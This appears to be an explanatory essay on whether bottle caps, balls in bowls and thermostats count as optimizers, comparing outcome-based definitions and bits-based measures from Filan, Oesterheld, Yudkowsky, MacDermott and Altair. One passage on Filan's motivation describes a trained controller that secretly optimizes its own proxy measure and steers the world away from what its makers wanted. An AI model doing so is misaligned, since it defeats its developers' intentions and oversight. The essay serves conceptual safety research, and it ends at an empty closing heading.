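# Bottle caps, bowls and thermostats as counterexamples to outcome-based definitions of optimization

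## The bottle cap, the ball in a bowl and the thermostat

In ordinary technical use, optimization means finding or making whatever scores best by some measure. In computer science, an optimization algorithm takes an objective function, which gives every candidate a score, and outputs a candidate with the best or nearly the best score. Engineers use the word more loosely, for improving a factory or a machine part until it suits its purpose. Researchers in AI safety, and in the branch of theory called agent foundations, want a broader concept that would apply to any physical system, whether a person, a tree or a trained neural network. According to *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, no formal definition is generally accepted, and people tend to feel that they know optimization when they see it.

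A bottle cap, a bowl and a thermostat pose problems for one natural definition of optimization, under which a system optimizes if it reliably brings about a particular outcome, however it does so. The cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, the bowl reliably brings a ball to the bottom, and the thermostat reliably holds a room near a chosen temperature. Few people would call the cap or the bowl an optimizer, and opinions differ on the thermostat. All three produce a stable result, but through quite different physics.

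### How the three systems work

A screwed-on cap keeps water in a bottle by closing the only opening through which it could evaporate or spill. It doesn't draw in water from outside. If someone spills a spoonful beside the bottle, that water stays on the table, and the cap blocks its way in just as it blocks the way out for the rest. The cap preserves whatever division between inside and outside existed when someone screwed it on, so it also keeps an empty bottle empty in the rain.

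The ball does move towards its end state. Let x be its distance from the lowest point along one horizontal line, counted as negative on the left. For small movements Newton's second law gives

m x'' = −k x − c x'

where m is the ball's mass, x' its velocity, x'' its acceleration, k the strength of the pull back towards the middle and c the strength of friction. University of Texas at Austin's *Damped Harmonic Oscillation* derives this equation for a mass on a spring and explains why it applies so widely. At any stable resting point the restoring force is zero, and on either side of that point it pushes back towards it, so for small displacements the force is very nearly proportional to the displacement. In the bowl, gravity and the slope of the wall supply it. The friction term is cruder. Air resistance, for instance, usually grows with the square of the velocity, and physicists choose the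 simpler form because it keeps the equation easy to solve.

Does the ball have to end up at the bottom? Its energy settles the matter. Write v for the velocity x'. The energy is the sum of a part due to motion and a part due to height:

E = ½ m v² + ½ k x²

Its rate of change is m v x'' + k x v, which is v times (m x'' + k x). By the equation of motion the bracket equals −c v, and therefore

dE/dt = −c v²

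A square is never negative, so the energy never rises, and it falls whenever the ball is moving. The ball stops for an instant at the far end of each swing, but the pull −k x is not zero there and sets it moving again. The ball can stay at rest only at the lowest point.

Gravity alone would not bring the ball to rest at the bottom. Without friction (c = 0), the ball's energy would stay constant and it would roll back and forth forever. The restoring force speeds the ball up on the way in and slows it down on the way out, so it does no net work on average over a full swing, whereas friction always takes energy away. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) derive the general result that damped systems lose energy at the rate at which friction does work, until they come to rest. When friction is weak, the width of the swings shrinks in proportion to e^(−ct/2m). For a 50-gram ball with c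 at 0.02 kilograms per second, the swings are half as wide after about three and a half seconds and a quarter as wide after seven.

A thermostat has parts with separate jobs. A sensor registers the room's temperature, a comparing element sets the reading against a set point (the temperature that someone has dialled in), and a switch turns a heater on or off. The room itself obeys an energy balance:

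C dT/dt = s P − U (T − T_out)

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the outside temperature, C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, P is the heater's power, U is the heat lost per second for each degree of difference between inside and outside, and s is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. *A Phase Model Approach for Thermostatically Controlled Load Demand Response* (2018) gives a switching rule for air conditioners, which also works for a heater if the signs are reversed. The heater turns on when the temperature falls below the set point by half a chosen margin, turns off when the temperature rises above the set point by the same amount, and otherwise stays as it was. Without the margin, small errors in the sensor's reading would switch the heater on and off needlessly, as the University of Exeter's *Temperature Controllers* explains for kitchen ovens. Ovens typically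 have a margin of 10 °C, but the actual temperature varies by more than that because the heating element stays hot for a while after the current stops.

*Exam 03 Dec 2007* (2007), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, includes a problem about heating a room. The room holds about 60 kilograms of air, which takes 60,000 joules to warm by one degree. The heater supplies 2,000 watts, and the room loses 100 watts per degree through its walls and through air exchange. If the set point is 20 °C and it is 10 °C outside, the room loses about 1,000 watts, half of what the heater supplies. The air therefore warms by roughly a degree a minute with the heater on and cools at about the same rate with it off. With a margin of one degree, the heater alternates between about a minute on and about a minute off.

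The thermostat can control the room's temperature only within limits. If the heater runs continuously, the temperature levels off where heat loss equals heat supply, at T_out + P/U, which with the same figures is 20 degrees above the outside temperature. The heater can therefore just hold the room at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside, but at −5 °C outside the room cools to 15 °C. The heater also cannot remove heat, so on a 28 °C day the room drifts up to 28 °C with the heater off.

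### States, targets and disturbances

Most attempts to define optimization borrow their terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose condition changes over time according to fixed rules. The state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, under a chosen description. The ball's state consists of its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a ball passing through the lowest point will move differently from one at rest there. The heated room's state consists of the temperature and whether the heater is on, because within the thermostat's margin the switch stays in its last position. For the capped bottle, *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines the state space as all possible arrangements of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle.

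The target set consists of the states that the system ends up in or stays in, and the basin of attraction consists of the starting states from which it gets there. The ball's target set contains one state, in which the ball rests at the lowest point of the bowl. Its basin includes every state in which the ball has less energy than it would have lying still on the rim. A ball that starts outside the bowl, or that someone flicks hard enough, ends up on the floor, and Flint stresses that every basin has such an edge. The room's target set is a narrow band of temperatures around 20 °C. Its basin is wide, because the air can start at 5 °C or 35 °C and still finish in the band, as long as the temperature outside stays between the two limits. The bottle's target set and basin are the same, because arrangements with all the water inside stay that way and no other arrangement leads to them.

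A perturbation is an outside disturbance that can affect either the system's state or its surroundings. Opening a window for a minute changes the room's state by cooling the air, and after the window closes, the heater brings the temperature back. A change in the weather alters the surroundings. If the heater ran at constant power with no thermostat, the room would still settle at a steady temperature, but that temperature would depend on the weather. NTNU calculates that if it became 2 °C warmer outside, this room would also end up 2 °C warmer, with 1.26 °C of the rise in the first ten minutes. With the thermostat connected, the heater runs for less of the time and the room stays in its temperature band.

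Other perturbations damage the system itself. Flint points out that a ball reshaped into a cube would no longer roll to the bottom, and a thermostat with a broken sensor will overheat or overcool the room. The capped bottle tolerates shaking and tipping, which would empty an open one, but nothing draws back a molecule that gets out.

Philosophers and biologists who study goal-directed behaviour use two more terms for much the same properties. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe persistence as the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a perturbation, and plasticity as the tendency to find such a path from a variety of starting points. Their example is a homing torpedo. It shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. It shows plasticity because it would also have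 found the ship if the crew had launched it from the west instead of the south. The path need not run through physical space, so Lee and McShea also count a house with thermostat-driven heating and cooling as goal-directed, in a space whose only dimension is temperature.

The ball has both properties too, which troubled philosophers of purpose long before anyone applied the point to AI. Mark Bedau illustrates it with a marble in a bowl in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The bottle cap has neither property, so the ball is the stronger counterexample. A definition that requires only a reliable result includes both objects. One that also requires a return after disturbance excludes the cap but still includes the ball, just as it includes the thermostat.

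### Judging by results or by workings

A definition of this sort is outcome-based, meaning that whether something optimizes depends only on the results it produces under various conditions. Under a structural definition, it depends on the parts and processes inside. From outside, the ball and the room look much alike, because in both a quantity returns to a fixed value after a disturbance. But the room contains a sensor, a stored set point and a switch, and the bowl has no equivalent of any of them. Philosophers have long been divided in the same way. Lee and McShea distinguish a behavioural tradition, based on flexible movement towards a goal, from a mechanistic one, based on feedback or some other internal organization. The best-known structural definition in AI safety, which Evan Hubinger and co-authors published in 2019, requires an internal search through options.

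The bottle cap example arose from a practical worry about machine learning. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan was considering deep reinforcement learning, in which a training process selects a neural network by how much reward its actions earn. Filan called the network a controller because it takes in observations and returns actions. The selected controller might do some optimizing of its own, choosing actions by how well they score on a measure that tracked the reward closely during training. In new conditions the measure and the reward may diverge, and the controller may steer the world towards high scores on its own measure and away from anything its makers wanted. The makers may never have known that their code contained an optimizer. Filan wanted to be able to read the controller's code and tell, before running it, whether it optimizes.

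An outcome-based definition is poorly suited to that job, because whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on what happens when it runs. Filan's main objection, though, was that such definitions misclassify systems. As he restates it in a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, this type of definition counts a system as optimizing for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be with the system absent or randomly scrambled. Water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, so by this rule the cap optimizes for keeping water in. Filan thought this was clearly wrong, because the cap is a rigid object and the optimizing happened earlier, when somebody who wanted the water to stay in designed it. He credits the example to Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, who came up with it in conversation.

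Filan offered no replacement definition, but he said he would look for one in how a system works. He considers gradient ascent an optimization algorithm. It repeatedly nudges a guess in the direction that raises its score, and he can tell from the procedure itself that each step improves the score a little, whereas a bottle cap can't be analyzed that way.

### What a good definition would have to do

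A usable definition has to get the clear cases right, excluding the bottle cap and including a computer running gradient ascent. Most people would exclude the ball almost as confidently, but *Defining optimization* accepts, a little reluctantly, that any system with a basin of attraction contains optimization, if only of a boring kind, and Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak case of what he calls an optimizing system. The thermostat can't be used to test a definition in this way because people don't agree on whether it optimizes.

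The verdict should also not depend on an arbitrary choice of description, but this is hard to ensure. If a dot is painted at the centre of the bowl, it marks the lowest point until the bowl is tilted. After a slight tilt, the ball still goes to the lowest point but no longer to the dot, so whether it "still reaches its target" depends on which description was meant. The verdict on the capped bottle can change too. If its target is the arrangements in which the water lies level and still, the bottle does move from many states to few, because water sloshes and settles much as the ball does. In the extreme case, if a system's target is whatever it happens to do, in every detail, then everything optimizes perfectly. A reply to *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* suggests admitting only goals that are simple to state in some background language. That rules out the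 absurd targets but makes the answer depend on the language.

Someone with the system in front of them must also be able to check whether the definition applies. Dovetail treats this as a separate task from finding the definition, because a definition can be exact and still give no practical way of applying it. The group therefore also looks for methods that work by approximation or under extra assumptions. An outcome-based definition does not always require a trial run. The energy argument above proves where the ball ends up without anyone rolling it, but it works because two numbers describe the ball's state and one short equation governs them. A trained controller may contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers and will meet surroundings that nobody has listed in advance. The usual way to learn such a system's results is to run it, which Filan hoped to put off until he had an answer.

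## Comparing the outcome with what would happen without the system

The definition that Filan attacked in 2018 fits in one formula. A system S optimizes for an objective G to the extent that this gain is large:

gain = E[G | S in place] − E[G | baseline]

Here E is the average over whatever is uncertain, such as the weather, and the baseline is the situation where S is absent or random. Optimization is therefore a matter of degree under this definition.

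The baseline is easy to leave vague. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, relies on a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without any optimization. These can be the probabilities if nobody acts or those under some default action, and the two may differ a good deal.

Filan attributes definitions of this type to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, and Caspar Oesterheld. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) rates an outcome by how improbable an equally good one would be without optimization. Filan does not name a work by Oesterheld, but he probably means *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), which puts the comparison into a formula.

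### Oesterheld's version

Oesterheld wanted to state preference utilitarianism precisely. This is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. His model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change their states by fixed rules. Nothing in such a world is labeled as an agent, so he needed a rule for telling which patterns of cells have which preferences. He starts with how someone might study a very odd organism, by putting it in different environments and seeing what it does to them. If some quantity rises wherever the organism goes, perhaps the organism wants it to rise. But entropy, a measure of disorder, rises almost everywhere with or without the organism, so its rise isn't evidence of a preference.

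Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives these ideas a form. Without the index that Oesterheld uses for time, it is

P(u | str) = P(str | u) P(u) / P(str)

The structure str is a pattern of cells, and the utility function u scores every possible history of the world. P(str | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose this structure. P(u) is the plausibility of u as a goal before any evidence, and Oesterheld suggests lowering it for goals that take longer to describe in some programming language. P(str) is the overall probability of the structure, summed over all the goals that might explain it.

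Suppose that 1,000 different pieces of plastic could sit on the neck of a bottle, and that ten of them seal it. An agent who wants to keep the water in picks each of those ten with probability 1/10, while an agent who doesn't care picks each of the 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Each piece that seals the bottle is therefore 100 times as probable if the agent has that goal. If not caring was initially 20 times as plausible, and these are the only two possibilities, then seeing such a piece makes the odds 5 to 1 that the agent wants to keep the water in. The piece gives almost no evidence that the agent wants more entropy. If 990 of the pieces raise entropy equally well, an agent who wants that picks each of them with probability 1/990, hardly more than 1/1,000.

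Oesterheld treats saying that u is the goal of a structure as equivalent to saying that an entity, possibly hypothetical, chose the structure with the goal of maximizing u. His reason is that a physical world contains only the structure and no "true intentions" behind it. Filan, however, wants to distinguish a bottle cap's goal from the goal of whoever chose it. Somebody did choose the cap to keep water in, and the formula correctly identifies that goal but attributes it to the cap.

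The mistake matters less for Oesterheld's purpose than for Filan's. Oesterheld applies the formula to every structure in the world, and he expects meaningless structures to receive high probabilities only for constant utility functions. These functions score all histories alike, so they never affect a decision. He also concedes that the probabilities are ultimately subjective and that no computer could calculate the whole sum.

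### The cap, the bowl and the thermostat pass

The cap easily passes this test, since the water could get out whether the cap was removed or cut into crumbs. *Defining optimization* lists the capped bottle among its difficult cases because adding one small part greatly reduces the number of places the water can end up.

In the ball example, S must be the bowl, because removing the ball would leave nothing whose position could be scored. G is then the closeness of the ball to the point on the table under the bottom of the bowl. Without the bowl, a ball given a slight push on the bare table rolls off in any direction, and a ball among the shards of a broken bowl stops wherever it gets stuck, so the bowl also passes the test.

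The thermostat also passes, but its margin depends on the baseline. In the same room as before, it is 10 °C outside and the thermostat holds the air within about half a degree of 20 °C. If removing the thermostat leaves the heater off, the air cools to 10 °C, and if it leaves the heater on, the air warms to 30 °C. Another baseline replaces the thermostat with a coin toss every minute. The heater then runs half the time, which on this day gives an average temperature of 20 °C. If G concerns only the long-run average, the thermostat does no better than the coin. If G is the share of time spent within half a degree of 20 °C, it is about a fifth with the coin and nearly 1 with the thermostat. On a day with 5 °C outside, the coin gives an average of only 15 °C, and the thermostat does better by either measure.

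### The liver and the bank balance

Yudkowsky's defence against the bottle cap counterexample is that he withholds the word "optimization" where a simpler description makes it unnecessary, and the cap is more simply described as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan granted this with some discomfort, because he thought that a system that pursues a goal badly and in complicated ways could be easy to predict from its source code and should surely still count as an optimizer. He still wanted a counterexample that the defence would not cover, so he chose a system without a short description, his own liver.

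Filan's bank balance is far higher than it would be without his liver, because he would not be alive to earn money if the liver were absent or worked very differently. The liver even looks close to optimal, since he finds it hard to imagine anything it could do, given how the rest of his body works, that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He would rather say that it detoxifies metabolites, synthesizes proteins and makes chemicals needed for digestion, even if that predicts its behaviour less precisely. He explains the link with money through evolution, which was more or less an optimization process for organisms that reproduce a lot, and which produced a body that can, among other things, earn money.

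Besides increasing how much money Filan has, his liver increases the number of emails he sends and how fast he wears out his shoes. A part that the whole can't function without will pass the test for almost anything the whole does.

Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, refuses to say whether the liver is an optimizer. A person trying to make money can overcome many obstacles, so he counts the person together with the economy as an optimizing system, and the liver as one of its necessary parts. To ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes is, for Flint, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion. (He excludes the capped bottle on separate grounds, because its water does not move from many states into few.)

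Flint's answer deals with the liver case, but it is less useful for Filan's purpose, because Filan was asking about one part of a system, the trained controller. Flint does allow that some systems divide neatly, such as a robot and the vase it is moving, but his answer gives no test for when a particular part counts as an optimizer.

### Proposed repairs

People who discussed Filan's argument suggested several ways to save the definition. One was to keep the experiment but conclude only that, if G is much higher with S than without it, S is *downstream from an optimizer* of G, and that optimizer may be something other than S. This works for the thermostat and for the bottle cap, which is downstream from a designer who wanted the water to stay in. Filan objected that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without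 a crust.

The proposer answered that S must also be causally downstream of the optimizer. The crust is billions of years older than the hotel chain, so it no longer qualifies. The liver probably doesn't either, because nobody produced it in order to earn more, although a man who drinks less so that he can keep working does have some influence on his liver. The bowl is still a problem for the definition, because a potter may have made it to hold soup rather than to gather balls, and a hollow that a river has worn into a rock gathers a ball just as well without any optimizer having caused it.

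The causal condition makes a system's classification depend on its history. Two identical caps would be classified differently if one came from a factory and the other from a lump of plastic that happened to melt into that shape. The condition also uses the word "optimizer" without defining it. It would not help Filan classify neural networks either, because every trained network is produced by an optimizer, the training process, whether or not the network itself optimizes.

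Another suggestion was to look for a nearer goal. The liver affects the bank balance through its owner's health, so it makes more sense to regard it as a health optimizer. The commenter who proposed this saw that the search for nearer goals has to stop somewhere, or every object becomes a maximizer of its own exact physical effects. A penalty for complexity would stop it, much as Oesterheld's P(u) does. But complexity depends on what the describer already knows. Most people would find "health" a much shorter description than a list of the liver's chemical tasks, but a medical scientist can state the list briefly and would prefer the list.

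Finding the intermediate goal requires tracing causes through the body, though not necessarily inside the liver. Even then, this repair only helps to choose among goals and does not establish that the system has one. For the bottle cap, it replaces "keep the water in" with "keep the opening closed", which is more immediate and just as simple, but the cap still counts as an optimizer.

A different commenter set conditions on an optimizer's parts, requiring some awareness of a system's state, at least two possible behaviours that affect that state, and a connection between the awareness and the behaviours that tends to raise an objective. The bottle cap fails because it has no sensor and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the blood, which carries very little information about the bank balance, so it does not qualify as an optimizer of the bank balance. The thermostat meets all three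 conditions because it has a sensor, a switch and a comparing element that connects them.

The commenter's doubtful case was a bubble in boiling water, which moves towards lower pressure. It qualifies only if we say it had the option of moving another way, and the commenter accepted that this depends on the circumstances. The ball is doubtful for the same reason, because it accelerates left or right depending on its position, which can be described as two options or as a single law of motion.

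These conditions classify the cases better than the other repairs do, but they amount to a structural definition, because applying them requires inspecting the mechanism for a sensor.

### When removing the player improves the result

The cap and the liver pass the test even though they do not seem to be optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes an optimizer that fails it. He adapted the case from a type of example used in a debate about moral responsibility and named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one such example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and shoots him. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has implanted a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for shooting Bob even though she could not have done otherwise.

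In Filan's version, he is playing the board game Go. He imagines what would follow from various moves and chooses those that make him more likely to win. Shin Jinseo, a Go master, is standing behind him unnoticed and will take over if Filan starts playing very badly, dies or vanishes. Suppose that Filan would win 70% of such games and Shin 99%. Removing or scrambling Filan raises his side's chance of winning, so his gain is minus 29 percentage points on the objective "win" and plus 29 on the objective "lose". The test therefore implies that he is optimizing to lose, although he is thinking only about how to win.

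Oesterheld's formula has the same problem. An agent who wanted this side to win and knew about Shin would be unlikely to choose Filan to play, so P(str | u) is low for Filan's actual goal.

The problem is the baseline, which depends on things that have no effect while the system is present. If a bottle has a foil seal under its cap, the water stays in with or without the cap, so the cap fails the test only because of the foil. If a more accurate backup thermostat takes over whenever the main one fails, the definition counts the main thermostat as optimizing against its own set point. One could remove the backup along with the system, but the definition has no rule for which parts of the surroundings to remove. Filan notes that other definitions work for his example. He thinks Flint's would count him as optimizing to win, though maybe only against a weaker opponent.

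A reply to Filan defends the test by questioning what his goal was. If he wanted his side to win, no matter who played, then keeping Shin away from the board is a failing, and a low score is fair. If he wanted to be the one who won, or to have fun, he scores well, because he would do neither if Shin played in his place. The reply allows only simple goals, so that no one can invent a goal to fit the case.

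It credits the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with a mathematical version of this idea. In one of her definitions, a rule of behaviour is goal-directed only if every rule that achieves the goal at least as well is considerably more complex than the goal and the assumed environment together. A bottle cap would not count as goal-directed, because staying put is about the simplest rule possible.

The reply concedes that simplicity does not help with mistaken agents, such as a player who doesn't know that Shin is behind him. Its own example is another Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with a single button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it actually destroys them. Alice likes paintings, so she presses the button regularly. "Create paintings" and "destroy paintings" are about equally simple goals, so the choice between them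 depends on the results, which suggest that she wants paintings destroyed.

One possible solution is to judge Alice across all the worlds she might be living in, given what she has seen. In most worlds where someone receives a lifetime of such proofs, the button does create paintings, and pressing it serves the goal we would expect. But this requires a probability for each world. If we judge every agent by the same probabilities, any agent with different ones will look silly. The alternative is to extract each agent's own probabilities and the terms in which it represents the world. The reply calls this problem ontology identification and describes it as the central one.

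A thermostat with a faulty sensor presents the same difficulty. If the sensor reads five degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 °C will hold the room at 15 °C. Comparing the room with and without the thermostat suggests a goal of 15 °C. One would have to read the set point to learn that someone had set it to 20 °C.

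## Measuring how improbable the outcome is

The gain in the last section is measured in the objective's own unit, such as degrees or games won, so we can't use it to compare a bottle cap with a thermostat. Yudkowsky's optimization power is always measured in bits. He proposed it in 2008, first in *Optimization* and then, about six weeks later, at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Calculating optimization power requires a list of possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best.

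Suppose there are N possible outcomes, and n of them rank at least as high as the one that came about, counting that one itself. Someone who picked an outcome blindly would do at least this well with probability n/N. In interesting cases this share is extremely small. Yudkowsky's example is that anyone who reordered the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He therefore takes the logarithm to base 2 and reverses its sign:

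OP = −log₂(n/N)

Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the worst 0, while a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20. Scores for independent achievements add up. Hitting a one-in-four target and, independently, a one-in-eight target has a combined probability of one in 32, so it scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

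Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which is seldom realistic. The version in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which Matt MacDermott published in 2023, uses the default distribution from the previous section instead:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the probability under that distribution. If the top two of eight outcomes had a combined default probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, the second best would score about ten bits instead of two. MacDermott scores an action with uncertain results by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes. A heater control that hits a 5-bit target nine times in ten and otherwise produces the worst outcome scores 4.5 bits.

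### Scores for the three systems

The following scores are only an illustration, based on round numbers and simple assumptions.

For the bottle cap, the outcome is the position of a single water molecule after a long time. The 1-litre bottle stands in a closed 50,000-litre room. By default, the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, and every position inside the bottle ranks above every position outside it. For the bowl, the outcome is which of 200 equal-area cells the ball is in. The cells are equally likely by default, and those closer to the lowest point rank higher. For the thermostat, the outcome is the temperature. Every temperature from 4 to 36 °C is equally likely by default, and those closer to 20 °C rank higher.

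| System | Outcome | Default probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Molecule is inside the bottle | 1/50,000 | 15.6 |
| Bowl | Ball is in the lowest cell | 1/200 | 7.6 |
| Thermostat | Room is within half a degree of 20 °C | 1/32 | 5.0 |

No threshold of optimization power separates optimizers from everything else. The thermostat has the best claim of the three to be an optimizer, but it scores lowest, so any threshold low enough to include it also includes the ball in the bowl and the bottle cap.

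The cap's score also covers only one molecule. A litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules. If each would by default wander through the room independently, their scores add up to about 5 × 10²⁶ bits, which makes the full bottle as improbable as that many fair coins all landing heads.

### How the description changes the score

These scores depend heavily on how finely we divide up the outcomes. With 20,000 cells instead of 200, the ball still comes to rest in one of them, and its score rises to 14.3 bits. If the whole bowl is one cell, the score is zero. A finer thermometer, however, doesn't change the thermostat's score. If it shows tenths of a degree, there are 320 possible readings, but the temperature keeps moving through ten of them, so the share is still 1/32.

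In an idealized bowl, where the ball stops at an exact point, the score has no upper limit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar case, the principle of least action, which says that bodies such as planets follow paths that typically minimize a physical quantity called the action. The commenter could never think of a path with a smaller action than the real one, and asked whether the principle was therefore infinitely intelligent.

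The score also depends on the size of the state space. If the room could have any temperature in a range of 64 degrees, the thermostat would score 6 bits instead of 5. Even a range from absolute zero to the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 degrees, would give it only 12.5 bits, less than the cap gets for one molecule. But if the bottle stands in a closed 16-litre cupboard, the cap scores 4 bits per molecule. A threshold of 4.5 bits would then include the thermostat and exclude the cap, but taking the bottle out of the cupboard would put the cap above the threshold too.

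Another early commenter complained that the score depended mostly on the size of the problem space. For example, a program that has to print the smallest whole number it can, and prints 0, scores 33 bits if its display has room for ten digits and 66 if it has room for twenty, although the problem is no harder.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that someone also has to choose when to score the outcome. After a minute, an open bottle still holds nearly all its water, so the default probability that a given molecule is inside is close to 1 and the cap scores almost zero bits. The cap reaches 15.6 bits only at a time when the open bottle would have dried out. For a process with no natural end, one may have to combine the rankings of all the states along the way.

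The ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a room can be at 20, 15 or 10 °C, each with a default probability of one third, and its owner values these temperatures at 10, 5 and 0 points. Reaching 20 °C scores 1.6 bits, and it would still score 1.6 bits if 15 °C were almost as good. MacDermott tried to correct this by using shares of value instead of shares of probability. The method subtracts the worst value on the list from each outcome's value, multiplies the result by the outcome's default probability, and finds the fraction of the total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example that fraction is 10/15, which gives 0.6 bits.

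This score depends on the worst outcome on the list, even if that outcome can't happen. If we add a fire with a value of −990 points and a probability of zero, the three temperatures are worth 1,000, 995 and 990 points more than the fire. The fraction falls to about a third and the score rises to 1.6 bits, though the room hasn't changed. MacDermott also examined a method by the researcher John Wentworth, in which extra bits equal extra points of expected value. Doubling all the points would therefore double the bits, although the size of a point is arbitrary. MacDermott's review ends without a satisfactory measure. Alex Altair, who writes Dovetail's pages on optimization, replied that he had never needed point values to understand optimization and that a ranking of outcomes was enough.

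### Choosing the default

An observer whose default is that balls roll downhill gives the lowest cell a probability of 1, so the ball scores −log₂ 1 = 0. This excludes the ball, but the bottle cap and the thermostat also score zero if the observer knows about them and therefore expects the water to stay in the bottle and the room to be about 20 °C. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished essay on the concept of optimization, points out that a default that includes the agent already takes its effects into account. Leaving the agent out requires imagining what the world would be like without it.

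The ball scores zero and the thermostat scores above zero only if the default includes gravity and the slope but not the sensor and switch. It isn't clear what would justify this, other than a prior belief that the thermostat optimizes and the bowl doesn't. It is not enough that the ball's motion is mechanical. Yudkowsky mentions a program that plays provably correct checkers from the normal starting position. He argues that if being mechanical ruled out optimization, this program would have no optimization power, because it solves the game as deterministically as water runs downhill. Yet he considers it the most powerful optimizer possible for that game.

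In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter worried that an optimization algorithm would no longer count as one for the person who wrote it, since that person knows where it will end up. A reply gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder assigns a default probability of 1/2,048 to the room being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, however sure the builder was that it would succeed, because the score depends only on how likely a tidy room was without the robot. One could avoid imagining the room without the robot by setting up the same mess twice and adding the robot only once.

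This works well for a robot that someone can carry out of the room, but with a thermostat it again raises the question of what to put in its place. In the previous section, a coin toss every minute kept the room within half a degree of 20 °C about a fifth of the time. Against that default, the thermostat scores 2.3 bits. If the heater stays off instead, the room takes on the outside temperature. If that temperature follows a bell curve around 10 °C with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the default probability of being within half a degree of 20 °C is about 1 in 1,900, and the same thermostat scores 10.9 bits.

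Another commenter on MacDermott's post thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default should make tacos less probable in the desert. But anyone who could say how much less probable would already know much about how hard the task is, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

Counting outcomes without a default leads to absurd results. If a list puts "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top, followed by an enormous number of ways in which they might break, then everything that happens seems to be very strong optimization for unbroken laws. The commenter who invented this list thinks that anyone who tries to do without a default ends up relying on one anyway.

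Altair hopes to make the measure independent of anyone's expectations by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of something. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about either. He thinks a system is objectively being optimized when the complexity of its state falls, though he was still working out the mathematics. By this standard, a freezing pond would count as being optimized, but the water in a capped bottle would not, because the cap only keeps it from becoming more disordered.

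The ball is a less clear case, because whether complexity falls depends on whether we include the atoms of the bowl and the air. The ball's own motion becomes simpler to describe as it settles, but friction passes its energy to those atoms, whose motion becomes more disordered. Yudkowsky discusses the same issue for entropy. Forcing a switch into a known position releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The result is an improvement only because we care about the switch and not the photon.

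### Altair's measures relative to default behaviour

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) uses a measure for the change between two states. If a system goes from state a to state b, its relative optimization is

OP(b) − OP(a)

The bottle cap now scores zero, because the water is inside the bottle at both the start and the end. A ball that starts in the outermost of the 200 cells still gains 7.6 bits, and a room that starts at 4 °C gains 5 bits when the thermostat brings it to 20 °C.

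However, some systems move up or down a ranking by default, so Altair adds a second measure, counterfactual optimization. It is the difference between the relative optimization in an individual case and the average over a set of starting conditions. He says such measures let us talk much more precisely about bottle caps, though he doesn't work through that example.

The score depends on what is in the set. If the set consists of bottles without caps, a typical molecule starts inside and ends outside, a change of −15.6 bits. The change for the capped bottle is zero, which is 15.6 bits better, so the cap scores 15.6 bits, as before.

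For the ball, the set could be all 200 starting cells in the same bowl, which makes the average gain 6.2 bits. A ball from the outermost cell gains 1.4 bits more than average, and one that starts right next to the lowest cell gains 5.2 bits less. These differences cancel out over all starting cells because the baseline now includes rolling downhill. Comparing the ball with balls on a flat table would give the bowl a high score again.

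A reader of the draft didn't see how counterfactual optimization applied to the bottle cap. He thought the cap wasn't an optimizer because it would stop keeping the water in if its surroundings changed. Flint's *The ground of optimization* also relies on robustness to disturbances instead of the improbability of the final state.

Altair also proposes reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. By this definition, the ball has optimization power only until it comes to rest. A thermostat holding a room at 20 °C has none, because the room is already as high in the ranking as it will get.

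### Thresholds and the coin-toss AI

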